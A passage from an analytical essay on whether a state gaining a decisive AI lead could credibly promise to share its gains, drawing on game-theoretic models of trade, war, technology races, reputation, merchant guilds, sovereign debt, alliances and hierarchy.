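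The agreement also depends on what the two sides fall back on after a breach. Park (2000), in *International trade agreements between countries of asymmetric size*, compared a tariff war, in which each country sets the tariff that suits it best and some trade continues, with *autarky*, in which trade stops altogether. Park found that the threat of autarky may give the small country more bargaining power. A likely reason is that a large country can profit from a tariff war but loses all its gains from trade when trade stops. The threat is hard to make believable, however. If each government expects the other to shut its borders, neither gains by opening its own, so mutual closure can sustain itself. McLaren nonetheless finds it implausible, because a government loses nothing by keeping its borders open in case the other does the same. Park also found that direct transfers under free trade,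 in place of matching tariff cuts, improve the worst outcome the small country might have to accept.

### How expecting a deal weakens the smaller side

In 1988 Canadians were debating a free trade agreement with the United States that either government could cancel on six months' notice. Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge, wrote a widely read pamphlet against it. She feared that Canadian firms would refit their factories for the American market, and that Washington could then win concessions by threatening to cancel. McLaren's paper models this objection.

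In the first of two periods, each worker in the small country chooses an industry and cannot change later. In the second, the two countries trade. A worker in the small country can make either *a* units of the export good or one unit of the good that competes with imports, while a worker in the large country can make one unit of either. The number *a*, which is greater than 1, therefore measures how different the two economies are and how much they can gain from trade. In the simplest case, people always spend half their income on each good.

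If the small country's workers expect talks to bring free trade, they all go into the export industry, so the country makes only exports by the time the governments meet. A tariff war would then leave it with almost nothing, while the large country would collect revenue worth a/2 for each of the small country's workers. Free trade without a side payment would be worth a to each worker. Avoiding the tariff war therefore saves a/2 per worker, which the governments split equally, so the small country keeps a/4 per worker and pays 3a/4 to the large country.

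If workers expect a tariff war instead, enough of them stay in the other industry to limit the damage. Each then ends up with √a, exactly what they would have had if their country had never traded. McLaren's formulas give these amounts per worker:

| Cost ratio a | Free trade with no payment | Payment to the large country | Left after expected talks | Left after an expected tariff war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
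| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 36 | 27 | 9 | 6 |

Below a ratio of 16, the small country does better if everybody expects a tariff war than if everybody expects cooperation. If the two goods are harder to substitute for each other, the large country gets all of the small country's wealth when people expect talks. If they are easier to substitute, the economies don't have to differ as much for the small country to do better with expected talks than with an expected tariff war.

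In the earlier example, a government chose to give up its leverage by closing its weapons programme. Here the country loses leverage through the decisions of individual workers, who each choose sensibly and ignore the small effect on its bargaining position. In McLaren's model, signing an agreement before the workers choose does not help, because the large country will accept nothing less than it expects to gain from later talks. His remedy is for the small country to subsidise the industry that competes with imports, giving up some efficiency to remain able to manage alone. A country that rebuilt its hospitals, ministries and companies around a hegemon's AI services would face the same trade-off.

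This effect is not universal. Park found that irreversible investments may strengthen the small country when the fallback is a tariff war and weaken it when the fallback is autarky. Timing can also help. Bond and Park (2002), in *Gradualism in Trade Agreements with Asymmetric Countries*, found that when only one of the two countries is tempted to break the agreement, the efficient agreement starts with some trade barriers and reaches free trade later. As in Ray's theorem, the best terms change over time even though the countries stay the same.

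### Why a fast shift in power can defeat a bargain

The tariff models compare pairs of countries whose sizes stay fixed. A promise to share an AI lead comes from a state whose strength is growing, and the others have to decide what to do before that growth is complete. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly that some peaceful settlement would suit both sides better. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot commit itself to a settlement it will later be strong enough to overturn.

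Suppose two states divide an income of 100 a year forever. With a discount factor d of 0.9, that income is worth 1,000 now. If they fight, the winner takes all of the income from then on, and each side bears a one-time cost of 50. At even odds, war is worth 500 − 50, or 450, to each. An equal split is worth 500 to each, so both prefer it to war.

Now suppose that one state's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% by next year. The declining state could then expect only 100 − 50, or 50, from a war, so its rival would have no reason to leave it more. This year, the rival can offer at most the whole year's income of 100. The best peace available to the declining state is therefore worth 100 + 0.9 × 50, or 145, while fighting today is worth 450. It attacks, although both states would have done better under a lasting equal split.

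In general, let F₁ be the value of war to the declining state now, F₂ its value next year, and y the yearly income. Peace fails if

F₁ > y + dF₂.

In this example, peace fails if the declining state's chance of winning drops from 50% to below about 44% within a year. Peace survives a fall from 50% to 10% in equal steps over seven years, because each year the rival can give up enough income to make waiting worthwhile for the declining state. The rival is then paying early, as we would expect from Ray's theorem, and the bargain breaks down only when power shifts faster than the rival can pay. A lasting gift, such as territory or knowledge, could be worth more than a year's income and so cover a faster shift, provided that the rival could not take it back.

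Fearon stresses that the declining state in this argument fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear an attack. Even an uncertain shift in power can be enough to make it prefer war. If there is some chance each year that the rival's odds of winning a war will jump to 90%, and otherwise nothing changes, the declining state prefers war once that chance exceeds about 15%. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may hold back because they doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, but this example implies that they will do so only if the doubt is strong.

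Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* put the condition in a form that does not depend on who makes the offers. Let R₁ and R₂ be what the rising state can secure by fighting now and next year, and let S be everything the two sides would save by avoiding war now. Peace fails if

dR₂ − R₁ > S.

In the example, R₁ is 450, R₂ is 850 and S is 100. The left side is 765 − 450, or 315, which is greater than S, so no form of bargaining can prevent war. Powell argued that several apparently separate causes of war, including the advantage of striking first and disputes over strategically valuable land, share the same underlying cause, a rapid shift in power.

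In such disputes, the concession itself shifts the balance of power. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 for Finnish islands near Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but giving them up might have made the next demand harder to resist, and the Finns fought instead. A state that agrees to stop competing in AI makes the same kind of concession, because stopping speeds up the shift in power that will later make the promise it received in return unenforceable.

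### A technology race that depends on the gap

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that does not shift the balance in this way. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge. In each period a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery beyond the current frontier may be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. In every later period, the state that reached it first receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

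Knowledge is also valuable before then. The two states split the benefit of each discovery they both have, while the leader keeps the full benefit of any discovery only it has. At the end of each period, the leader can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

Under the deal that Stafford and Trager examine, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it, and both have fewer accidents. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and both go back to what they would do without it, which is often to race.

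Stafford and Trager work through a case in which a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A leader working alone would take 25 periods on average to develop it. The winner then gains 1 in every period, and the loser loses 4. The deal holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard defects because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader defects because it would probably win a race anyway and prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*.

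Lower stakes make the deal harder to reach in this case. When the loser of a race loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse it at every gap because it has less to fear from a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a different model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide more of the outcome. The two results are compatible, since high stakes can make a race worse and also make the leader more willing to make concessions to avoid one.

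The leader could offer money instead of knowledge, but the gap would keep growing. As the leader's research carries it further ahead of the idle laggard, a race threatens it less, and it is willing to pay less to avoid one. In some cases it gets so far ahead that the laggard would no longer race, and the payments stop. Because the laggard foresees this, the agreement unravels as one with a known end date does. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. Its advantage over payments is greatest when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. When discoveries come slowly, payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases only payments work.

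A deal can survive a very wide gap. If accidents would do enough harm compared with the ordinary benefits of AI, the leader will share however far ahead it is, to keep the laggard from doing risky research. The laggard's leverage comes from the harm it might do by accident, which does not shrink as it falls behind. It doesn't need to threaten the leader, because it would do the research for its own benefit. But if ordinary AI is worth so little that a distant laggard would give up unprompted, the leader has nothing to prevent and shares nothing. Fear of accidents has led rivals to share before. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety during the Cold War, although Washington did not share everything it had.

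Stafford and Trager find that some of these bargains survive even if one side cannot see what the other is doing. When the leader's discoveries are secret, the leader can instead promise to hand over one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. The deal can then fail by bad luck, because the laggard cannot tell a leader with no discoveries to share from one that is cheating. When the laggard's research is secret, the laggard may still prefer not to cheat, since it receives the leader's technology anyway and would have to pay for its own research and risk an accident. These findings come from numerical calculations and hold only for some values of the model's parameters.

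Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected that they would be accepting a permanent disadvantage and getting nothing in return. American intelligence had judged several of these countries able to build a bomb within a decade. The final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as a case of the middle range, in which the countries without weapons were close enough to the superpowers to matter to them but far enough behind to accept a deal. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty committed Washington to such help, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to pursue weapons.

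The nuclear powers already had their weapons when they made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the bargain lasted. They still had a reason to keep it because other countries could build weapons too. A 2004 United Nations report counted at least 40 states with the industry and science to do so at fairly short notice.

The model has no such later stage. When one state reaches transformative AI, neither has any further moves, and the winner collects its benefit while the loser suffers its loss for ever. The leader does not share the final discovery. The deal therefore shows how a leader might secure restraint on the way to a decisive technology, and the laggard accepts it knowing that it will lose. A promise to share what comes afterwards, such as the 2024 offer on AI, would need some reason for the winner to keep sharing, and the model contains none.

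### Why both sides would want a deal early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a promise about the period after that transition. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

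Winning is then worth 4 and losing 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the total equally would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times what it needs to match the gamble. Together the two need only 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. This surplus shrinks as the odds become more lopsided.

| Leading power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the other would accept | Left to bargain over |
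|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting therefore tends to shrink the surplus. If the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will move them to 90–10 one way or the other, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought proves that the expected surplus never grows with time, whatever the starting odds, so long as both powers share an estimate of the odds and revise it rationally. If the two always split the surplus in the same proportions, the trailing power would want to sign soon and the leader would have a reason to hold out. But the trailing power can offer the leader a larger share of today's surplus, and both then gain from signing at once.

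The result depends on the two powers agreeing about the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95%, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. Either power would reject an equal split if it put its own chance above about 92%. The result also depends on the shape of the utility function. A power that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units, so it would gain nothing from an equal split.

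A power that wanted a deal beforehand may also not keep it afterwards. Once one power has the advantage, it can take the other's 5,000 units and double its holdings. On the logarithmic scale this gains it only 0.3, whereas the deal had raised its prospects by 1.7, from 2 to 3.7. The temptation is fairly mild for a power with these preferences, so even a modest attachment to its word might hold it back. But if it has no such attachment, the other side has no way to punish it for defecting. Forethought expects a power in this position to defect, and discusses ways to prevent either side from reaching that position or to bind both in advance. It also considers agreements that expire after, say, 20 years. These limit the harm from a bad bargain, but whichever power is stronger at the end would dictate the new terms, and both might race to be that power.

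## Reputation and joint punishment by the weak

A hegemon deals with many weaker states at once, and when it cheats one of them, the others may react too. If they do, the hegemon risks losing all of their cooperation each time it breaks a promise to any of them.

### Why strangers trust a long-lived superior

Economists study this with a small trust game. In the version in *A Primer in Game Theory*, a partner first decides whether to trust a superior. If the partner refuses, it gets 0.5 and the superior gets nothing. If the partner trusts the superior and the superior honours that trust, each gets 1. If the superior abuses it, the superior gets 2 and the partner gets nothing. When they meet only once, the superior will abuse any trust it receives. The partner expects this and refuses, so both get less than they would if trust were given and honoured.

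In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) considers a superior that lasts while its partners come and go. Each partner knows how the superior treated earlier ones, and trusts it only if it has never abused anyone. Abuse brings the superior 2 once and nothing afterwards, while honouring trust brings 1 every time. In the condition c ≤ d(v − w), v is 2, c is 1 and w is 0, so the superior keeps its word if its discount factor d is at least one half. A newcomer turns away a known abuser out of self-interest, because refusing brings it 0.5 and being abused brings it nothing. This makes the threat easier to believe than retaliation that would leave the retaliator worse off.

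This works only if the newcomers hear of the abuse and act on it. Suppose only a fraction q of later partners do so, while the rest go on trusting. A superior that cheats from now on then gets w from the partners who react and v from the rest, and the largest share it will honour falls from d(v − w) to dq(v − w). The first hegemon in the earlier table, which would honour 54 if everyone reacted, would honour 27 if half of them did. The partners' trust must also be worth something to the superior.

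Kreps also explained how a reputation can restrain someone who will not be around for long. As the 2010 notes on Kreps describe it, a seller can buy a business name, use it for one period and sell it on for the same price, unless he has abused it and made it worthless. With the payoffs above, he behaves well if the name sells for at least 1, the extra he could make by cheating. Governments inherit a state's good name from their predecessors, but an outgoing president cannot sell it to the next one. If the president breaks a promise, the state may lose trust built over decades, but the president will bear that loss for only a few months.

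### What the merchant guilds did

Medieval rulers had to win the trust of foreign merchants, who arrived with valuable goods and no army. A ruler could promise them safety and then rob them, or save money by not protecting them. In Boston, Lincolnshire, in or shortly before 1241, English traders beat and robbed a group of Flemings after one of the Flemings accused a local man of not repaying a loan. Edward I conceded in 1283 that poor protection was keeping merchants away from England and harming the kingdom.

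Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that once trade had grown, the fear of losing one merchant's future tolls could not restrain a ruler. Trade is at its efficient volume when one more merchant would add nothing to its total value, so at that volume the town loses almost nothing when any single merchant leaves. Greif set out the argument at length in a later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

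Suppose, with invented numbers, that x merchants bring a town trade worth 2,000x − x² a year, which peaks at 1,000,000 with 1,000 merchants. At that peak, the town takes a toll of 5% and spends 3% on protection, which leaves it 20,000 a year. It saves 30 by failing to protect one merchant. If he never comes back, yearly trade falls by 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the town's lost income is worth about 0.2 today. If he persuades nine friends to stay away too, the town loses about 18, which is still less than it saved. If all 1,000 stay away, it loses 180,000, far more than the 30,000 it could save by protecting nobody.

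Greif's general result is that a joint embargo can protect the efficient volume of trade if

p ≤ (t − p) × d/(1 − d),

where t is the toll and p the cost of protection, both as shares of the value traded. The town may cheat only a few merchants and hope that nobody notices, so the result also requires the chance of an embargo to be at least as large as the fraction of merchants cheated. The embargo works because it makes the town weigh the average merchant's custom, which is valuable, where it would otherwise weigh only that of the last merchant to arrive.

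Some embargoes succeeded without much organisation. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders from North Africa a 10% tariff instead of the legal 5%. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia, and he dropped the extra charge after a year. But he had mistreated the whole group, so nobody needed persuading that the dispute concerned them, and a rival port was available.

Embargoes usually fail because their own members break them. As merchants leave, each one who remains becomes more valuable to the town, which can then credibly promise to treat him well. In the example, the town would have reason to protect up to 909 merchants just to keep each one's own business. If merchants returned until 909 were trading again, the town would lose less than 1% of its revenue, too little to deter it from mistreating them. When German towns boycotted Bruges in 1358, Bruges offered merchants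 from Cologne privileges to bring them back.

Cologne refused, which Greif attributes to the guilds' power to punish their own members. A guild typically held exclusive trading rights in its home town, including a monopoly of retail trade and exemption from tolls. A member who broke an embargo could lose the income from these rights. Flemish rules of 1240 barred anyone who defied a guild decision from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants. In 1284, after an attack on a German ship, the German towns embargoed Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Famine forced the Norwegians to make amends.

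The German merchants in Bruges could not hold the city to its promises until their home towns could enforce a boycott. In 1280, after years of abuse, they moved their trade to Aardenburg along with most of the other foreigners. Bruges negotiated for two years and won them all back. It then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. The Germans' local office had authority only over Germans in Bruges, so it could not stop others from taking their place. Meanwhile the German towns had learned to discipline one another, and they expelled Bremen from their trading offices abroad for refusing to join the embargo on Norway. When the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309, the city gave in and kept its promises, and trade flourished for about fifty years. They boycotted Bruges again in 1358, with permanent exclusion for any town or person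 who broke the boycott. It ended in 1360 with privileges written in great detail to prevent disputes over their meaning.

An embargo did not always make a ruler keep his next promise. The ruler of Tabriz, on the trade route to the Persian Gulf, confiscated the goods of Genoese merchants in 1340. Genoa declared an embargo, and in 1344 the ruler promised compensation and better treatment. The merchants returned, and many of them lost their goods and their lives. When a later ruler invited the Italians back, they stayed away because he could offer only his word.

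Economic historians disagree about how much of this was due to the guilds. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but did not need to punish its members. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, sees guilds as a means for businessmen and political elites to take a larger share of the economy at everyone else's expense. On her reading, a ruler who welcomed a guild may simply have expected a share of the gains. Against an older version of this view, Greif argues that a cartel should have reduced trade, whereas trade grew. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before an agreement of 1161 secured its merchants' property. It more than doubled afterwards, although the agreement cut the 10% customs fee by only two percentage points. One port's figures cannot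 settle the dispute, and Greif himself describes how the Hansa, the league of German towns, later used its strength to crush competitors.

If Greif is right, a strong party can gain from helping the weak to organise. Rulers allowed foreign merchants to elect consuls and hold their own courts, which made it easier for the merchants to boycott a ruler and therefore safer for them to come. A hegemon that deals with its partners one by one may get better terms from each, but it gives up a way to make its promises credible.

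### When the punishers would rather forgive

Suppose twenty weaker states cooperate with the first hegemon in the earlier table. Their joint cooperation is worth 60 a year to it, but losing any one state would reduce that by only 0.5, because the others would fill most of the gap. If each state could punish only breaches against itself, each could secure a share of 0.45, or 9 in total. If all twenty withdrew after a breach against any of them, they could secure 2.7 each, or 54 in total. Joint punishment increases the total they can secure sixfold, but cannot raise it above the cooperation surplus.

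The twenty would also have to be willing to carry out their threat. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt threats that hurt both sides, because the victim may propose to overlook the cheating and carry on, and a cheater who expects this has little to fear. Their paper, which covers two-player games, shows that a threat can survive such a proposal if the punishment leaves the cheater worse off and the victim at least as well off as before the breach. Reparations fit this description better than a permanent boycott. The weaker states might therefore do better to threaten the hegemon with some years of higher payments than with breaking off relations. The Norwegians, for example, had to make amends to get their grain back. A hegemon will agree to pay only if it wants the cooperation back.

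### The debtor that can manage alone

States borrow abroad even though a lender can seldom seize much if they default. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz proposed in 1981 that countries repay to keep their reputation, since a country that defaulted could not borrow again. In *Sovereign Debt* (1989), Bulow and Rogoff set out to refute this for small countries.

Suppose good and bad years alternate and the interest rate is 5%. A country borrows 100 in each bad year and repays 105 in each good one. Then, in one good year, it refuses to repay, puts 100 of the 105 in a foreign bank and spends the other 5. In the next bad year it withdraws 105 instead of borrowing 100, and in the next good year it deposits 100 instead of repaying 105. It is 5 better off every year from then on and never needs to borrow again. Lenders can foresee this, so they would not have lent in the first place.

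Bulow and Rogoff prove that, whatever the pattern of loans and repayments, the threat of losing future credit cannot by itself make a country repay if it can save. Once its debt is at its largest relative to the value of its future output, the country can stop repaying and use the money to buy the same protection against bad years, paying in advance. The most it can borrow is therefore today's value of the penalties that creditors could impose directly, such as seizing its assets or obstructing its trade. Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical work by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton, who found that poorer countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on their past repayment.

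The argument holds only if someone will accept the defaulter's money. If every bank refused its deposits, the country could not save abroad, and the boycott would work again, much as an embargo did when no merchant broke it. Bulow and Rogoff assume that lenders compete and would not all keep to such a refusal. They also concede that a default might damage a country's reputation in other matters, such as trade, but then the country can borrow only as much as it would lose from that damage.

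Cole and Kehoe's *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1997) builds on that concession. In their model, people who see a government break its word in one relationship stop trusting it in others, and the prospect of this wider loss of trust can support large debts. The two papers disagree mainly about how far distrust spreads, and neither claims that a bad reputation restrains a state that doesn't need trust in any of its dealings. Patell and Guest put some weight on a similar spread of distrust, which they discuss as international audience costs.

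How much a hegemon loses by breaking its word depends on what it could still buy with cash. A state that has broken its word can usually go on dealing with others by paying first. It then loses only the benefit of paying later and access to whatever no one will sell it on any terms.

### How often states keep their alliances

Military alliances offer the best statistical evidence on broken promises between states, because their terms are written down and war shows publicly whether states keep them. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, reported that states honoured about 75% of their alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. She reasoned that leaders sacrifice something to form an alliance, so they mostly sign those they expect to keep. She expected violations to come from states that lose less by reneging or whose circumstances have changed since they signed.

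The data supported her on both counts. Major powers and non-democracies violated their alliances more often than other states, and a change in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted violation. A state on its way to hegemony has two of these risk factors, because it is a major power whose strength has changed a great deal since it signed. But the study covers no state with a decisive advantage, and the rises in power between 1816 and 1944 are a modest guide to how such a state would behave.

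*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the record to 2003 and found that states kept only about half of their commitments, 66% up to 1944 and 22% from 1945 onwards. These rates cover only alliances tested by war. An alliance that deters every attacker is never counted, while one that looks weak may invite the attack that tests it. The rates therefore probably understate how reliable alliances are in general, and the fall after 1945 may partly reflect a change in which alliances were tested. But if states mostly promise what they would have done anyway, the rates overstate how much a treaty changes behaviour.

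Leaders who break promises do seem to be penalised. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, traced reputations through individual leaders and found that those who had broken alliance commitments were less likely to gain new allies. But unreliable states still find some allies. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* starts from the puzzle of why anyone allies with them, since an unreliable partner is a poor help in war and a poor deterrent. A small state with a dangerous neighbour and one possible protector may have no better choice, and the protector will know it. Hegemons are the only possible protector more often than other states are.

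### When the hegemon stops needing partners

A state that promises a share of winnings it does not yet have needs others' trust until it has won, and breaking the promise before then would badly hurt it. In the coalition that Amodei first proposed in 2024, for example, members that make chips or chipmaking equipment could withhold them from a leader that cheated. Once the leader can make these things itself and has the benefits, it can pay in advance for anything else it wants, so it needs its reputation much less.

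A rising state's record of keeping promises is weak evidence of how it will act once it is dominant. A state that planned to cheat after winning would still keep its promises until then, because it would need partners as much as an honest state does. Only a promise kept when the state could have broken it with little harm to itself distinguishes an honest state from one waiting to cheat, and a rising state may have few chances to keep one.

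The hegemon may also stop needing some partners before others. Suppose that three allies still bring it 40 a year between them, while ten poorer states that gave up their own programmes bring it nothing. If the three would withdraw over a breach against any of the thirteen, the hegemon would honour shares totalling up to 36 a year across the whole group. But the three would lose by withdrawing, and the hegemon could offer them better terms to stay, as Bruges did with Cologne. Cologne held firm because the other German towns could shut it out of a trade it valued. The ten have nothing comparable to withhold from the three.

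## Authority as a bargain between unequal states

The weaker states described so far decide year by year whether to cooperate with a hegemon. David Lake thinks many of them have entered a more lasting arrangement, in which they accept that a stronger state may give them orders. In *Escape from the State of Nature*, Lake (2007) grants that no authority stands above all states but argues that one state can still have authority over another. He describes a *relational hierarchy*, a bargain in which one state accepts another's authority over some matters in return for order. If he is right, a dominant power has a reason to keep its promises even without an enforcer, because it loses its right to command if it breaks them.

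### Order in return for compliance

In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake (2009) defines political authority as rightful rule. A state with authority over another has the right to issue commands and punish disobedience, and the other has a duty to comply if it can. A mugger can also make people obey, but nobody thinks he has a right to. Inside a country, authority usually comes with an office, as when Arnold Schwarzenegger went from film actor to governor of California by winning a recall election. No institution can appoint one state to rule another, so Lake turns to the social contract, in which authority grows out of an exchange. The dominant state supplies order, and the subordinate state obeys the commands needed to maintain it and regards them as legitimate.

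Order here means safety from violence, secure property and an expectation that people will keep their promises. A hegemon can enforce promises between two of its subordinates, much as Hobbes's sovereign would, but it cannot enforce its own promises to them.

A dominant state's authority over a subordinate is rarely total. A subordinate might accept an order not to ally with anyone else but refuse an order to join a war. The more kinds of action the dominant state can rightfully regulate, the more hierarchical the relationship, and empires are the extreme case. The relationship lasts only if both sides do their part, and subordinates withdraw their recognition from a protector that does not protect them.

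Losing that recognition would hurt the dominant state because it makes ruling easier. Panellists at a Carnegie Endowment discussion of Lake's work argued that leading countries use their power most efficiently when other states support them. After American troops entered the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States (OAS) created a joint force within days, and the operation later came under Brazilian command. The Latin American contingent was always less than 14% of the size of the American one, but Lake thinks it mattered as a symbol.

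A hegemon can also turn this support against a subordinate that wants to leave. After Cuba rejected American authority, the OAS declared Marxism-Leninism incompatible with the inter-American system in 1962, and in 1964 it voted for mandatory sanctions on all trade except food and medicine. The medieval embargoes worked because the weak acted together against the strong, but here the weaker states helped the United States act against one of their own. A subordinate that withdraws alone may therefore be punished severely.

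### Showing that authority will not be abused

A state takes a risk when it gives another state authority over its alliances or currency. Lake argues that the dominant state must therefore show that it will not abuse its position. It can limit its own freedom to act, for example by giving other states a say in its decisions. It can also signal restraint in ways that a state planning to exploit its subordinates would find too burdensome. Seeking a regional body's approval before using force does a little of both. On this account, the United States weakened its own authority when it invaded Iraq in 2003 without the backing of lesser states.

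The dominant state must also deliver the order it promised, sometimes making sacrifices to do so. Lake reports that dominant states are significantly more likely to join a crisis when one of their subordinates is involved. They don't always join, and he thinks this is partly deliberate, since a completely binding promise of defence would encourage the protected state to take risks. But a vague promise makes it harder for subordinates to tell a prudent refusal from a breach.

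Arrangements that look like restraint can also extend control, as Lake argues of NATO's early history. NATO's supreme commander in Europe has always been an American general who reports to the president. Washington also threatened to rearm West Germany, unilaterally if necessary, to extend its authority over other European states. These states badly wanted the protection they received, but they were under pressure when they chose it. Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, argues more generally that the amount of coercion a dominant state uses is an unsatisfactory way to distinguish kinds of hegemon.

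### Measuring American authority

Nobody can observe legitimacy directly, so Lake looks for four signs that a country has placed itself under American authority. His data cover the years 1950 to 2000.

| Sign | Measure | Highest score in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| American troops | Troops in the country per head of its population | Panama |
| Few independent alliances | 1 divided by the number of allies it does not share with the United States, counting itself as one; zero if it has no American alliance | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
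| Link to the dollar | Four steps, from a floating currency to a currency board or use of the dollar itself | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Dependence on American trade | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the shares for the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council; never below zero | Canada |

The troop and alliance scores make up an index of security hierarchy, and the dollar and trade scores an index of economic hierarchy. Lake scales each index so that the highest score in 1995 is 1.

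These signs show dependence more clearly than consent. Lake reasons that a government that fails to find other trading partners over many years has tacitly accepted American influence. But a government with no other partners available would get the same score. The alliance measure also misses states such as Saudi Arabia and Israel, which relied on American protection without a formal treaty.

### What lower defence spending shows

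The main finding of the 2007 article is that states in hierarchical relationships spend a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states. *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, reports that the effect appears for security hierarchy but not for economic hierarchy. Lake suggested that he might have measured economic hierarchy badly, or that economic subordination does not guarantee protection.

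The chapter also reanalyses Lake's data to estimate the size of the effect, using a statistical model that suits skewed spending figures better than Lake's linear regression. The model controls for a country's income, military capability, degree of democracy, other alliances and current disputes. A security score 0.1 higher is associated with defence spending about 14% lower, which is the difference between 3% of GDP and about 2.6%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 22%. If the pattern held from 0 to 1, spending would be about 77% lower, but few countries have scores high enough to test this. Economic hierarchy again has no reliable effect.

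Lake's results call for some caution. In a footnote to *Regional hierarchy*, he notes that the coefficients on hierarchy typically become insignificant once the model allows for differences between regions. He attributes this to the difficulty of separating the effect of American authority on a single country from its effect on a whole region, since the United States has tended to dominate neighbouring countries together. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if Latin American governments spent little on defence for some local reason and also happened to be under American influence. Statistics of this kind cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

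Other researchers find that American protection does not always lower defence spending. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) found that defence spending was higher in regions with larger American deployments, although the effect was smaller for states that hosted more of the troops themselves. Spending also rose with American deployments among NATO allies. DiGiuseppe and Shea (2021), in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort*, describe the evidence on alliances and spending as mixed and argue that only allies who receive signals of reassurance cut their defence budgets.

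A simpler explanation for low spending is that protected states *free ride*, letting their ally pay for a defence they would otherwise have to buy. A free rider need not think that its protector has any right to command it. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, questions whether free riding happens on a scale that matters, partly because scholars usually assume that states will not leave their core security to others. Lake's results are consistent with states trading obedience for protection, but also with states accepting protection without giving obedience in return.

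Under either explanation, governments that cut their defence budgets were relying on an American promise, which is better evidence that they believed it than any statement of trust. Relying on it also weakened them, much as expecting a deal weakens the small country in McLaren's trade model. A protected country that spends less on its army and, as Lake also finds, opens itself more to trade becomes less able to manage without its protector. The bargain may therefore shift in the dominant state's favour even if neither side breaks it.

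### Authority on loan

Companies face a similar problem when a boss lets a subordinate make decisions. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) point out in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that the boss can always overrule the subordinate later, and no court will stop it. Formal authority therefore stays with the boss, and the subordinate can decide only as long as the boss allows it. The arrangement can last if the boss would lose more by overruling the subordinate than by accepting his decisions. A subordinate who expects the boss to respect his choices works harder to find good projects, and he will stop doing so once the boss has overruled him.

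Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting one of the subordinate's decisions would cost the boss 50, while overruling it would lose the boss extra effort worth 10 a year, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that effort is worth 90 now, so the boss accepts the decision. If the effort is worth only 5 a year, or 45 now, the boss overrules it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also consider selling the business unit, which puts its decisions legally beyond the boss's reach.

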